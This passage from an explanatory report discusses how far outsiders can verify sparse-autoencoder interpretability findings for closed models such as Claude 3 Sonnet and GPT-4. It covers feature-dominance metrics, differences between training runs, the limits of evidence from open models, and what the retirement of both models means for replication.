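### Findings that depended on open weights

Anyone who judges a dictionary by a random sample of features gives each feature the same weight. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that this is misleading because a few features account for much of the activity. They define a feature's dominance on an input *x* as its share of the total activation:

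$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

One study evaluated hundreds of autoencoders for several families of open models. In dictionaries with thousands of features, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, and over 30% in some autoencoders. The dominant features were systematically less interpretable than the rest and more redundant, meaning that several had nearly identical decoder directions.

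Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features, of which 990 are readable and the other ten supply 30% of the activation. A researcher who checked a random sample of features would correctly estimate that 99% are readable, but would miss that 30% of the activation has no explanation. Measuring that share requires the values of all the active features at the same token, but the Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 pages show one feature at a time.

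Zhang and Wang say that dominant features contribute most to the model's computation, but their measure doesn't support that claim. Dominance measures activation, and in Anthropic's two ablation prompts, a feature's activation poorly predicted the effect of ablating it. Their analysis is worth repeating with ablation effects in place of activations, which is possible with their published code and autoencoders.

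Outsiders can also train new autoencoders on an open model to test whether those with good scores learn the same features each time. In one comparison on Google's Gemma 2 2B, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens scored almost as well as one trained on 500 million, with 0.995 against 0.997 for preserving the model's predictions and 0.648 against 0.689 for automated interpretability. The paper's full title includes a warning that such results do not guarantee that the two autoencoders learned the same features. Even if a company published excellent scores for a closed model, outsiders would not know whether another training run would produce the features in its browser.

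### Why an open model cannot settle a claim about a closed one

If an outsider found a code error feature in Gemma 3 27B that passed every test in the table above, this would show that sparse autoencoders can find such features and make Anthropic's claim more plausible. But feature 1M/1013764 could still be a detector of odd spellings, because it belongs to a different model with different training data and came from a different kind of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that even two autoencoder training runs on the same model can produce quite different features.

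A failure in a small model doesn't reliably predict one in a larger model either. GPT-2 small's features mix information about countries and continents, but a larger model's features might not. Chaudhary and Geiger hoped to repeat their test on bigger models with more knowledge.

An outsider who measured the quality of the GPT-2 small features and assumed the same for GPT-4 would probably be too optimistic. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found random activations harder to interpret in GPT-4. They also report that larger models in the GPT-4 family need larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of active features is held constant.

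Open models are more useful for checking the method of evaluation. If labels written from top activating examples are too broad across several open models, readers have good reason to suspect that labels a company wrote the same way for a closed model are too broad as well. But readers can't tell from this which particular labels are wrong.

### Later releases for closed models

Both companies have continued to publish research on the internal features of closed models. In March 2025 Anthropic released interactive attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which show how features influence one another as the model answers a prompt. Readers can browse graphs for prompts that Anthropic chose, but can't generate graphs for their own prompts. Neuronpedia lets users do this for open models such as Gemma 2 2B, with a tool based on Anthropic's method.

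OpenAI's 2025 work on persona features and Anthropic's July 2026 paper on verbalizable representations also concern models with private weights. Readers can browse whatever the papers make public, but they cannot recompute the closed models' internal activity.

### The retirement of both models

Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 July 2025, six months after giving notice, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Requests to the model on Anthropic's platforms now fail. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, which also sold access to Claude models, set their own retirement dates.

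OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company shut down one early version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and scheduled the other, along with the general "gpt-4" name, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. By mid-November OpenAI no longer listed GPT-4 among its upcoming shutdowns, so the October shutdown almost certainly went ahead.

With these models retired, customers have lost the ordinary model as a control. They have not lost any direct test of a feature page, because they could never see feature activations. While Claude 3 Sonnet was on sale, anyone could have sent it the scam email prompt 100 times and counted the refusals, or checked that it knew the London boroughs. Customers can no longer do either on Anthropic's platforms. Such checks were always less certain for GPT-4, because Gao and colleagues call the model only "GPT-4 itself", without a version number.

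Outsiders could still test Claude 3 Sonnet in the future if Anthropic cooperates. The company acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model. It has committed to keeping model weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again. It has retired Claude Opus 3, the largest model of the same generation, but still offers it to paying subscribers of its chat service.

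Chat access to Claude 3 Sonnet would let outsiders run only the control again. They could test a feature only if Anthropic had also kept the autoencoder, which its commitment on model weights does not mention, and ran it on text they supplied. OpenAI tells developers they may sometimes be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. For GPT-4, that would provide the model's replies but not its features.
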